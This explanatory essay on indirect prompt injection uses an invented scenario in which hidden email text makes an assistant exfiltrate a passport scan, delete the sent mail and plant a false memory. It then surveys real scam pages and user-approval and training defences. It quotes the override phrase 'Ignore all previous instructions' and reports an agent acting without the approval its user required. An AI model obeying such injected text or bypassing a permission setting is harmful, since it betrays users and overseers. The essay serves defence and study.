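An attacker can steer a user without making false statements. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who controls only the text attached to his product. He knows nothing about the user and can't change the product's listed facts. But he can add general instructions that direct any assistant reading the text to keep the product in focus, connect it with what the assistant knows about the user, and offer to help with the next step. The assistant then uses the user's preferences and history to write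 a personal sales pitch.

The researchers tested this with GPT-5 as the assistant and six other setups in which a language model played the user. Compared with neutral product text, the instructions increased the share of simulated users who chose the product by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. Real people might be easier or harder to persuade. The result is still relevant to any defence that asks for the user's approval, because the simulated users made the final decision themselves, based on advice the seller had influenced.

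It can be hard to say where persuasion becomes an attack. Sellers have always described their products favourably, and an assistant that reads a product page will be somewhat influenced by the description. The seller in this experiment goes further by giving orders to an assistant that is supposed to work for someone else.

### One attack from start to finish

Suppose Nadia runs a small design studio and uses an assistant, MailBrief, to summarise her email. MailBrief can also send and delete messages and save notes between sessions. Nadia and MailBrief are invented, but the attack in this example follows the pattern of Li and colleagues' email scenario, in which the agent replies to a malicious message with private information and then deletes the evidence.

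| What happens | What Nadia sees | Could she notice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She connects MailBrief to her account | A list of permissions: read, send, delete, save notes | She could notice that summaries don't require sending or deleting, but there is no attack to see yet |
| An email arrives with instructions in invisible text | A printing firm's question about paper sizes | No, even if she opens it |
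| She asks for a summary, and the software copies her new mail into the model's input | A message that MailBrief is reading 12 emails | No, because the application doesn't display the input |
| The model searches her mailbox for a passport scan | At most, a line in an activity log | Hardly, since searching her mail is part of its job |
| The model sends the scan to a stranger | Nothing, or an approval prompt | Only if MailBrief asks first and shows the recipient and the attachment |
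| The model deletes the sent message | Nothing | Only if she checks her deleted mail, or a log that the model can't alter |
| The model saves a note that the printing firm is a trusted supplier | Nothing | Yes, if she opens the list of saved notes and sees one she doesn't recognise |
| The summary appears | "A printing firm asked about paper sizes. No reply needed." | No, because it matches the email she can see |
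| Weeks later, a lender writes about a loan in her name | The letter | She notices the harm, but has no reason to connect it with the email |

Nadia trusted MailBrief to read her mail as she would, save only true notes and do nothing beyond the summary. The attacker exploited all three assumptions with one message.

Ordinary diligence wouldn't have saved her, because comparing the summary with the email would have shown that the summary was accurate and made her trust MailBrief a little more. Her chances of catching or stopping the attack depended on how the application was designed: what permissions it asked for, whether it paused before sending, and whether it kept a log and a readable list of notes. Only the permissions and the pause came early enough to keep the scan in her mailbox.

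### Attacks observed outside laboratories

Schwartzman's leak, Yang and colleagues' stolen birthday and Li and colleagues' scenarios demonstrate that an attack can work under conditions a researcher arranged. To learn whether anyone is attacking real users, researchers have to search for planted instructions they didn't write.

Google published one such search in April 2026. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. They used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection.

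Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an instruction to answer in a silly tone. Others were meant to promote a business, keep AI agents away from a site, or add useful context to any summary of the page. A small number were meant to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought the destructive ones were unlikely to succeed, and found little use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't say how many pages that was.

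AI News (2026) claimed in its report on this work that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had found instructions on pages and no agents that obeyed them.

A larger study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page for every 100,000 addresses. A few templates accounted for most of the injections. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so a user wouldn't have seen them. Many were meant to protect a site's content or detect automated visitors, not to harm users.

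The same researchers ran 5,200 trials to test whether models would obey the instructions. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was lower when models received a version that preserved the page's structure, presumably because the structure helps them tell a hidden comment from the main text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. On these figures, the web is still far from full of them, although one well-placed page can reach many people.

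Some of the planted instructions are clearly criminal. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, Unit 42, describes a scam page for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. The intended victims were shoppers, who might never have used an AI assistant. Unit 42 found the page in use but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker. It also found a page designed to make an agent sign its user up for a paid subscription, and a fake betting site with instructions meant to make AI systems recommend it.

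A payment scam that became public in mid-2026 comes closest to this section's threat model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a website that posed as software documentation. Its owner had filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would find it. Hidden text then presented a $3 licence as the routine way to fix an error. A user who had asked for help with code would have seen, at most, a small charge. A director at Zscaler told SC Media that the low price may have been deliberate, because it avoids fraud alerts and fits within the spending limits people typically give agents.

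Zscaler tested the site on its own agent with 26 different models, and four of them paid. The company says this demonstrates "measurable real-world impact", but the payments took place in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, with no real money and no spending limit. Mascellino (2026) mentions the sandbox in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a news report with the same title as Zscaler's. SC Media adds that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small sum the site requested, so although the site was real, there is no evidence that an agent ever paid its owner.

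Zscaler found a second site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text describing it as the official site. None of the 26 models treated the fake as official when they were also shown the real site. When they weren't, two models did, each in a different test. An agent that made this mistake could have sent a user who asked for the login page to the fake one.

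Reports of new attacks on agents often describe research. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, wrote that four teams "broke AI agents" within ten days in July 2026, and all four were researchers. One team, from Manifold Security, showed that a browser extension could fake a user's click in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and make it read the user's email, documents and calendar. The attack didn't require an adversarial prompt, because the software didn't check whether the click was real. If the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, it would read them silently.

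The observed cases come mostly from the public web because that is where researchers can look. An attack like the one on Nadia would leave one message in a private mailbox, and no archive collects such messages. Email providers are best placed to count them. Microsoft's 60-day review covered email, but it looked for links that planted advertising in an assistant's memory, so it wouldn't have found hidden text that asked for a passport.

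## The case for keeping the user in the loop

MailBrief could have protected Nadia's passport scan by showing her the recipient and the attachment and waiting for her approval before it sent the email. People who want to keep the user in the loop think an application should do this before any action with serious consequences. They see it as an addition to safety training and technical limits, so that if those fail, the person whose money or data is at risk can still stop the action.

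Some advocates of keeping the user in the loop are human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines. Li and colleagues argue that security research has mostly treated the agent as the victim and neglected the people an attacker can turn it against. Platforms also advise developers to keep users involved. In a section headed "Keep a human in charge", Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* asks Android developers to show a confirmation dialog before a model changes a setting, buys something or sends a message.

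Government agencies also support human approval. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), issued guidance on AI agents jointly with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. TechInformed reports that the agencies want a human to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. They also want systems to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which is relevant to attacks like the one on Nadia, where the model erased the sent message. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends human approval for external emails, changes to access rights, scripts and data sharing. In an organisation, the approver may be an administrator rather than the person using the assistant.

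### Why ask the user

One argument is that no technical safeguard catches everything. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that known attack techniques succeeded against the company's browser assistant less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests, but warns users that "The risk is not zero" and that new attacks may get through. OpenAI also acknowledges that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of connecting an assistant to the web.

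This shows that a backup would be useful, but not that the user would be a good one. Users help most when they know something the software doesn't, such as whether they have ever dealt with the recipient of an email. They can't see white text on a white page, but a filter can read it.

Users also differ in what they want. A company could protect passport details by letting its agent send them only to recognised airlines. That rule would block someone who books through a specialist travel service, and it would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use this example to argue that users need rules of their own as well as those a company sets for everyone. They also found a safeguard that misjudged what a user wanted. ChatGPT refused their request to send an email containing the words "Ignore all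 previous instructions", which resemble an attack, and cited OpenAI's safety checks.

The argument from users' wishes is weaker when the request already makes clear what the user wants. Nadia asked for a summary, so there is no need to check whether she also wanted to send her passport to a stranger. The argument is stronger in cases like the $3 licence in Zscaler's coding scam, since some programmers would pay that to fix an error and others wouldn't.

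Supporters also appeal to consent. Anthropic holds users responsible for everything Claude does in their browser, including messages and purchases, even though it prohibits Claude from making purchases. Someone responsible for an action has a fair claim to be asked first. But companies can use consent to shift blame. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says that labelled features come without the company's standard warranties, and that people should turn them on only if they understand the risks. Clicking to approve an action is poor evidence of consent if the user didn't understand the action or could refuse only by abandoning the whole task.

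### The mechanisms compared

Applications can involve the user in several ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they demand.

| Mechanism | When the user meets it | What they must judge | Attack it can counter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-time disclaimer | Before starting, or when turning on a feature | Whether to use the feature at all | None in particular |
| Persistent reminder | Beside every reply | Whether this reply needs checking | False or slanted answers |
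| Interrupting alert | When software detects something suspicious | Whether the suspicion is right | Attacks the detector recognises |
| Approval prompt | Before certain kinds of action | Whether this action serves the task | Unwanted payments, messages or deletions |
| Plan review | Before the work begins | Whether the proposed steps fit the task | Detours that start after approval |
| Standing rule | In settings, before any task | What the assistant may do in all future cases | Any action in a forbidden class |
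| Restricted mode | In settings, or for one chat | Whether safety is worth the lost features | Data theft through outside connections |
| Simulated attack | In a training session | How to tell that an agent has gone wrong | Deception that no dialog flags |

### Notices and alerts

Li and colleagues designed three warnings for their experiments, each more intrusive than the last. Their disclaimer appears once, at the start, like a cookie banner. It meets the minimum requirement of telling users about a risk, but they read it before they have anything to judge. Earlier research on security warnings had found that people often disregard static notices, so the researchers also built more active warnings.

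OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label, an exclamation mark inside a shield, beside certain features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex, so that users see the warning when they are deciding whether to use them. For example, a developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label on the settings screen, with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when such access is appropriate. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to remove the label from a feature once its safeguards are good enough for general use, so users can also infer from the label that the company doesn't yet trust its own defences for that feature.

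The persistent reminder in Li and colleagues' study is a small icon and warning beside each of the agent's replies, modelled on the padlock in a browser's address bar. It reminds users of the risk without interrupting their work. But the same warning appears beside good and bad replies, so it can only prompt users to look for evidence elsewhere.

A log of the agent's actions provides some of that evidence. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google's browser agent lists each step as it works and lets the user pause it, stop it or take over. Anthropic tells users of its browser assistant to watch for a sudden change of topic, an unexpected website or a request for sensitive information. Watching a log works only if the attack is visible and slow enough to interrupt, and Yang and colleagues' theft of a birthday from ChatGPT took five seconds.

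The most intrusive of the three warnings is a dialog that appears when the agent produces something suspicious and halts the work until the user responds. Li and colleagues want such alerts to be specific, noticeable and actionable, and they want checking to be easy. A link to the competitor's own website would help a traveller warned about an odd price more than advice to be careful would.

In a real product, software has to decide what is suspicious. Claude in Chrome uses one classifier to screen the content Claude reads and another to check its actions. It either blocks a risky action or pauses it for the user's approval. An alert can therefore let the user correct a false alarm, but it can't protect against attacks the classifiers miss, because those don't trigger an alert.

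### Approving an action or a plan

An approval prompt can work without detecting an attack, because the type of action is enough to trigger it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that names the app and the proposed action. The user can deny the action or allow it once. Depending on the action and the account, the user may also be able to allow future low-risk actions, or all supported actions, without being asked again.

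Google's agent in Chrome asks the user before opening a sensitive site, such as a bank, and before signing in with a saved password. Parker writes that it "will try to pause" before it completes a purchase, sends a message or takes a similarly consequential action. For sensitive sites, the browser checks the address against a fixed list, so the wording of a web page cannot affect the result. For other actions, a model may have to identify which ones are consequential, and it can be wrong.

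The user has to compare the details on the card with the task they set. A compromised model can't disguise the recipient and the attachment if ordinary software copies them from the tool call, but if the model writes the description, the attacker may in effect control its wording.

Even an accurate confirmation card doesn't help if the attacker has already changed what the user wants. In Li and colleagues' travel scenario, the card would describe the booking correctly, and a user misled by the false price would have good reason to agree.

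Plan review lets the user make one larger decision instead of many small ones. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a version in which Claude lists the websites it intends to visit and its approach, and the user approves the plan or asks for changes. Claude then works without asking about each step, but it needs permission to use a website outside the plan and still checks with the user before sensitive actions such as downloading a file. An instruction on a listed page therefore can't easily send Claude to an attacker's site without the user being alerted. The plan offers less protection if the attacker controls a page on a listed site, or if Claude read the malicious text before writing the plan.

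Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar plan mode. The agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, then proposes changes before it edits anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can edit the plan in a text editor, send the agent back to keep planning, or approve the plan. When approving it, the user chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent proceed while an automated reviewer checks its actions.

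Plan review is becoming less common in the browser version because Anthropic is moving subscribers to a new side panel in which Claude makes no plan for approval. In the panel's manual mode, the user decides on each action and can allow it once, allow everything on that website or refuse. The user sees each step more closely but no longer sees in advance where the steps are leading.

### Standing rules and restricted modes

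A standing rule doesn't depend on the user's attention at the moment of attack. If Nadia had set MailBrief never to send email, her scan would have stayed in her mailbox however convincing the hidden instruction was. The drawback is that she would have had to send all her replies herself.

ChatGPT offers up to four settings for connected apps: always ask, read without asking, approve low-risk actions automatically, or carry out every supported action. Users can set a default and override it for a particular account. In workplace versions of Claude, administrators can mark each action of a connected service as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, and users can't change this. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action applies in every mode, including one that skips almost all other checks.

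Some defaults guard against changes the user hasn't seen. Anthropic's platform requires approval before an agent uses any tool from an outside server, unless the developer changes that setting. With the default in place, the server's owner can't add a new tool later and have it run without approval.

Choosing the classes is the hard part. Many settings separate reading from changing, but reading can also leak data. In Yang and colleagues' demonstration, ChatGPT leaked the birthday just by reading web pages. Rules for connected apps also don't cover cases the user didn't foresee, whereas an approval prompt shows the actual recipient and amount.

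A restricted mode removes many of these decisions by turning off a set of features. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes one for ChatGPT that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, disables agent mode and Deep Research, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files or showing images from the web. On personal accounts, it also blocks connected apps from making changes that conflict with its protections.

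OpenAI's feature is meant to stop the last step of data theft. If a hidden instruction makes the model request a web address that contains private information, the request doesn't leave OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server never receives it. This in effect removes one of the three conditions in Willison's advice on agents, a way to communicate with the outside. Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Help* that the feature "looks really good to me".

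When OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode in February 2026, it offered the mode to organisations, for people such as executives and security teams, and said most users didn't need it. In June it began offering the mode on personal accounts. Users can turn it on in the security settings and turn it off for a single chat.

The mode doesn't stop the model from reading or following injected instructions. A malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still distort an answer. Because the mode leaves memory unchanged, a note planted there about a "trusted" supplier could still influence a recommendation. The mode also doesn't change Codex's network access. OpenAI says it can't guarantee that data won't be stolen, partly because users may keep some apps enabled.

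### Practice with simulated attacks

Permission settings don't protect users from misleading advice that leads them to approve an action. To guard against it, users have to get better at noticing that something is wrong. Li and colleagues propose a "security flight simulator" for people who use agents. The trainee carries out a realistic task, such as ranking job candidates, with an agent that an attack has already compromised. The exercise is meant to teach them what such an attack looks like from the user's side, without real losses.

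The experimental platform could also be used to train users. It supplies working email, documents and code, and it records what the agent read and did, so a trainer could show where the attack entered. This training is demanding, since a session with three scenarios took about 40 minutes. But users may be able to apply what they learn in other products, whereas a standing rule applies only in the application where they set it.

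The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends a cheaper form of training, in which organisations teach staff to treat AI output as untrusted and to be wary of prompts that tell a model to ignore its instructions or enter a debug mode. The warning about prompts is useful against user-driven injection, where the user can read the text before pasting it, but less useful against hidden text in an email.

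### From the user's choice to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that take account of individual users' permissions. They separate the steps a permission has to go through before it limits an agent: the user specifies what they want, the system derives a rule from it, and something enforces the rule while the agent runs.

Suppose a traveller types, "Only give my passport details to the airline I'm flying with." A model might turn this into a rule that blocks any tool call containing the passport number unless the recipient is the airline in the current booking. Ordinary code could then check each call against the rule. But if the model misinterpreted "airline" and wrote a rule that allowed any website that sells flights, the code would reliably enforce the wrong rule, and the traveller might never find out.

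Six of the surveyed systems accept instructions in ordinary language, and five offer a menu with options such as "always", "once" and "never". Others need security labels or structured rules, and one lets users write program code. Five don't let the user state a policy and instead predict one from the user's request or other context. Nine can apply the user's specification exactly as given, which removes the risk of mistranslation but may require the user to write it in a form a computer can apply.

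Twelve systems have deterministic enforcement, meaning the check works the same way every time. Michael and Roesner count systems that stop and ask the user among these, because the pause is reliable even if the user's answer isn't. Some other systems have a model judge each action or write new checking code for each request. An injection might influence the model in either case.

Besides deterministic enforcement, the researchers identify two other common aims: low effort for the user, which 12 systems pursue, and formal rules (those with a precise logical definition), which 11 have. Five of the low-effort systems also have deterministic enforcement and two others have formal rules, but none of the 21 systems fully combines all three. This is probably because users find it easiest to write a sentence, and turning that sentence into a formal rule requires either a model, which may misinterpret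 it, or a user with the skill to do it. Michael and Roesner still think the combination is achievable.

They also found that six proposals state no threat model. Ten treat the agent as well-meaning but liable to make mistakes or fall for an injection, and only one guards against the company that provides the agent. Leaving out the threat model matters even for the design of a simple prompt. The prompt can repeat a tool's own description of what it does if the danger is a careless agent, but not if the tool's maker may be malicious, as in the travel scenario, because the description is then part of the attack.

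Users may also change their minds. Only six systems clearly let them alter or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other systems adjust their rules based on what the user allows or denies but offer no way to undo this, so one hasty click could affect many later tasks.

### What current assistants let users control

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. All except ChatGPT's agent mode asked the user to approve at least some actions. Agent mode controls a remote browser. The researchers found no permissions to set in it, and it opened Gmail without the approval that ChatGPT needed elsewhere.

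The products generally made it easier to change permissions than the research systems did, but some controls were misleading. The researchers set Claude to require approval before creating an email draft, but it created one without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked. In Cowork, new sessions started without earlier permissions, but reopened sessions kept them. The researchers found no way to withdraw such a permission permanently within the app.

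Their findings on particular products are already going out of date. In June, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked users to approve every action covered by a permission, and they couldn't find a way to approve anything in advance. OpenAI's current settings allow advance approval.

Companies disagree about whether asking should be the default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permission modes, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks in Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app. In this mode the agent can edit files in its workspace but must ask before using the internet or going outside the workspace. Desktop users can select the less supervised modes only after enabling them in settings, where they see a warning that full access significantly increases the risk of data loss and leaks.

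Anthropic, by contrast, now starts both Claude Code and the new browser side panel in a mode where an automated reviewer checks actions and the user sees far fewer prompts. It still tells Claude Code users not to treat this mode as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations, and tells browser users to closely watch work that involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. To follow this advice, users have to recognise that a task is sensitive before it starts, which is difficult in cases like Nadia's, where she thought she was only asking for a summary.

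## The case for training the model to resist

If the model inside MailBrief had ignored the instruction hidden in the printing firm's email, Nadia wouldn't have needed a warning, a setting or a pause before sending. Supporters of safety training want this to be the normal outcome. They argue that a defence inside the model protects all users without any effort on their part, including those who skip warnings and never open the settings page. The developer can also improve it with each release.

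Part of the argument is about fairness. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork is meant for people who don't program, and the company told them to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison, quoted in VentureBeat, objected that it is unfair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". Willison himself would limit an agent's tools, but his objection also supports the case for fixing the model.

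The other part of the case is scale, because a developer that finds a weakness can correct it once for hundreds of millions of users, who would otherwise each have to learn about it separately. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) argues that safety methods have to scale with the models' capabilities, and that the company's older ways of searching for weaknesses didn't.

Developers combine training with other defences. OpenAI describes the model's trained refusals as one layer of its defence against cyber abuse, alongside classifiers outside the model and later detection of misuse. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI chose to invest further in the model layer.

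### Refusal training

A model trained only to predict text will continue a request for a phishing email as readily as a request for a recipe. Refusal training makes the model more likely to refuse the phishing request.

The developer starts with a collection of requests. Some are harmful, such as a request to write a phishing email, and others only sound harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. The model writes two answers to each request, and a person picks the better one. That would be a refusal for the phishing email and a full answer for the programmer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

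This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was in use by 2022. Late that year Anthropic published a variant in which a language model judges which answer is less harmful, using a written list of principles. The developer can change the policy by editing the list, without paying people to relabel thousands of answers.

Early refusal training mostly taught models to make a yes-or-no decision about the request. OpenAI has since moved to what it calls safe completions, where training rewards a safe and useful answer instead of a correct decision to refuse. The model can explain in general terms how a poison affects the body, for example, and leave out how to make it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports its tests with difficult prompts under this heading. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's safety tests.)

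Refusal training is aimed at jailbreaks and would have done little for Nadia, since finding a file and emailing it is an ordinary request.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

One defence against prompt injection is to train the model to give more weight to instructions from some sources than from others. Researchers at OpenAI proposed a method for this in 2024, called the "instruction hierarchy". The developer's instructions rank above the user's, and both rank above any in web pages, emails and tool results.

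The training data consists of conversations in which a lower-ranked source gives an instruction. If the instruction is compatible with what the higher-ranked sources want, the model learns to follow it. If it conflicts, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the instruction. A bank's assistant that has to write in plain sentences should therefore agree when a customer asks for shorter answers but not when they ask for emojis. If a web page it is summarising contains an instruction to use emojis, the assistant should ignore the instruction and carry on with the summary.

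Commercial developers soon adopted the idea. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash implement such a ranking.

The ranking fails if the model confuses one source with another, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, or if the user pastes in the malicious prompt.

### Fine-tuning on structured inputs

Structured-input training focuses on separating instructions from data. StruQ, which first circulated in 2024, reserves special markers for the start of the instruction, the data and the response. The application puts the user's request in the instruction part and the email or web page in the data part. It deletes any copies of the markers from the data so that an outsider can't forge a boundary.

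The model then has to learn to respect the markers. Chen and colleagues, some of whom had developed StruQ, applied its recipe to four small open models. They took about 51,000 ordinary examples, each pairing an instruction with a good response. They left half unchanged so that the model would stay useful, and planted an injected instruction in the data of the rest. The target responses always answered the real instruction and came from the undefended model, which preserved its style.

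Undefended models followed an average of about 27% of the injections in a benchmark of more than 31,000 hand-designed attacks. After structured training, the average fell to between 0.2% and 0.5%, depending on the version of the method.

One of those versions, SecAlign, also uses an example of what the model should not do. In Nadia's case, the input *x* would contain her request and the email with its hidden instruction. The preferred response, *y⁺*, is "A printing firm asked about paper sizes." The rejected response, *y⁻*, is a tool call that searches her mailbox for a passport scan. Let *p* be the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and *p₀* the probability that a frozen copy from before the training assigns to it. SecAlign adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

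loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( *p*(*y⁺*|*x*) / *p₀*(*y⁺*|*x*) ) − ln( *p*(*y⁻*|*x*) / *p₀*(*y⁻*|*x*) ) ] )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model has to move from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the summary a probability of 0.2 and the mailbox search 0.4, and β is 1. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the summary's probability to 0.4 and lowers the search's to 0.1. The bracket is now ln 2 − ln 0.25, or about 2.08, so σ is 8/9 and the loss is 0.12.

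StruQ's loss is −ln *p*(*y⁺*|*x*), which falls from 1.61 to 0.92 in this example. It would also have fallen to 0.92 if the probability of the search had stayed at 0.4, because the formula doesn't include the rejected response. SecAlign's loss would have fallen only to 0.41 in that case, and training would have pushed harder to make the search less likely.

SecAlign's extra pressure doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues also tested attacks in which a program with full access to the model searches for a string of characters that makes the model obey. With the same fine-tuning technique, these attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 10% of the time after StruQ and 1% after SecAlign. For Falcon3, the figures were 73% and 82%. Developers therefore can't assume that a training method that protects one model will protect another.

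### DefensiveTokens

Developers who build an application on another company's model usually can't retrain it. They can add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to follow instructions in the data, but this made no difference in Chen and colleagues' large benchmark, where the models still followed about 27% of the injections.

Chen and colleagues' alternative, DefensiveTokens, is halfway between training and configuration. A model converts every token it reads into a long list of numbers. The researchers created five new tokens that don't correspond to any word and gave them random numbers. They then adjusted those numbers, about 20,000 in all, using StruQ's training examples and loss, and left the model unchanged. This took an hour on four data-centre processors. The company that makes the model would do this once and publish the tokens. Developers could put them in front of the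 input when an application reads material from strangers, and leave them out when it doesn't.

The tokens reduced the success rate of the hand-designed attacks to 0.24%, about as low as retraining the whole model did. They had less effect in a test with tool-using agents, where attacks succeeded about a fifth as often as before on average, but for the model Qwen2.5 the rate fell only from 23.5% to 15.8%. Attacks that a program had optimised against the tokens still succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 95% without a defence.

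No developer could get the same effect by choosing different words for a prompt. In Llama 3.1, the numbers representing the new tokens were more than a hundred times larger than those representing ordinary ones. The new tokens also reduced answer quality less than the other defences the researchers tested.

But the tokens protect users only if the developer adds them, whereas one of the main attractions of training is that it protects users whatever the developer does. If the maker of MailBrief forgot to add them, Nadia would have no protection and no way of knowing. Chen and colleagues also say that the method doesn't apply to jailbreaks.

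### Adversarial training

The methods described so far depend on examples of attacks, and a fixed set of examples soon goes out of date. In adversarial training, the developer keeps looking for new ones. A red team attacks the model to find its weaknesses. The developer adds the successful attacks to the training data, along with the responses the model should have given, then retrains the model and sends it back to the red team.

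*SEAS* (2024) describes a system that automates this loop by generating attacks and using them to update the target model. After three rounds, the model was about as safe as GPT-4, which was then a high standard.

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a model trained to red-team other models. It learned through self-play, in which an attacking model improves by breaking a defending model while the defender improves by resisting, so both must keep changing their approach. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI's latest models did so well on the usual robustness tests that the tests revealed little. OpenAI intended GPT-Red to find the remaining weaknesses before a wider release.

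This is the best support for the claim that trained resistance can improve with each release, because the attacker can get stronger along with the models. But the defender may learn only the habits of one particular attacker. A person outside the company may try an attack that GPT-Red would never produce, so good results in the company's own tests don't guarantee that trained models can cope with attackers who adapt.

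### Developers' scores for prompt injection

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October system card for the models behind the paid and free versions of ChatGPT, reports jailbreaks and prompt injection separately. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the card, Sol resisted 99.99% of the time and Luna 99.79% in a test of whether the models follow the ranking of instructions. For indirect prompt injection, the figures were 97.13% and 95.80%.

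The lower scores are the relevant ones for someone in Nadia's position. By those scores, indirect attacks succeeded about 4% of the time against the free model and about 3% against the paid one, so training doesn't protect all users equally.

OpenAI said it used GPT-Red in these tests, a method it also uses to train its models, so the attacks may have resembled ones the models had already learned to resist. The scores are therefore better evidence that the training worked as intended than of what an outside attacker could achieve.

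Anthropic reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security company. The benchmark also allows a comparison between developers. The figures below show how often an attacker succeeded at least once within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces most of them, and The Decoder gives the one for Fable 5.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
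| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The attacker succeeded against Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time when limited to one attempt. The success rate over repeated attempts is higher, and it matters more to an attacker who can send a thousand emails.

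These results date from July 2026, before GPT-6, so they don't show how OpenAI's current models compare. OpenAI's own 97% comes from a different test and isn't comparable with Anthropic's 2.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describe the newer models that the two companies released in November.

Progress has been fast. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Gray Swan may have used different attacks in the two benchmarks, which could explain some of the difference in results. But Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same benchmark, and attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5. The success rate barely changed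 between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a new release doesn't guarantee much improvement.

Opus 5 did even better as a browser agent. No attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, the true success rate could still be about 2%. They weren't a random sample, because attackers choose what to try.

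Developers also run and interpret many of these tests themselves. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating the model. This is a reason to want outside confirmation, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Developers' scores for jailbreaks

In a jailbreak test, an attacker usually receives a list of forbidden requests, and testers count how many the attacker can get the model to answer. In a multi-turn test, the attacker can continue the conversation after a refusal, as many of Yu and colleagues' participants did.

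鲍 reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna both resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attempts the attacker had. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions, and attributes this to new training techniques.

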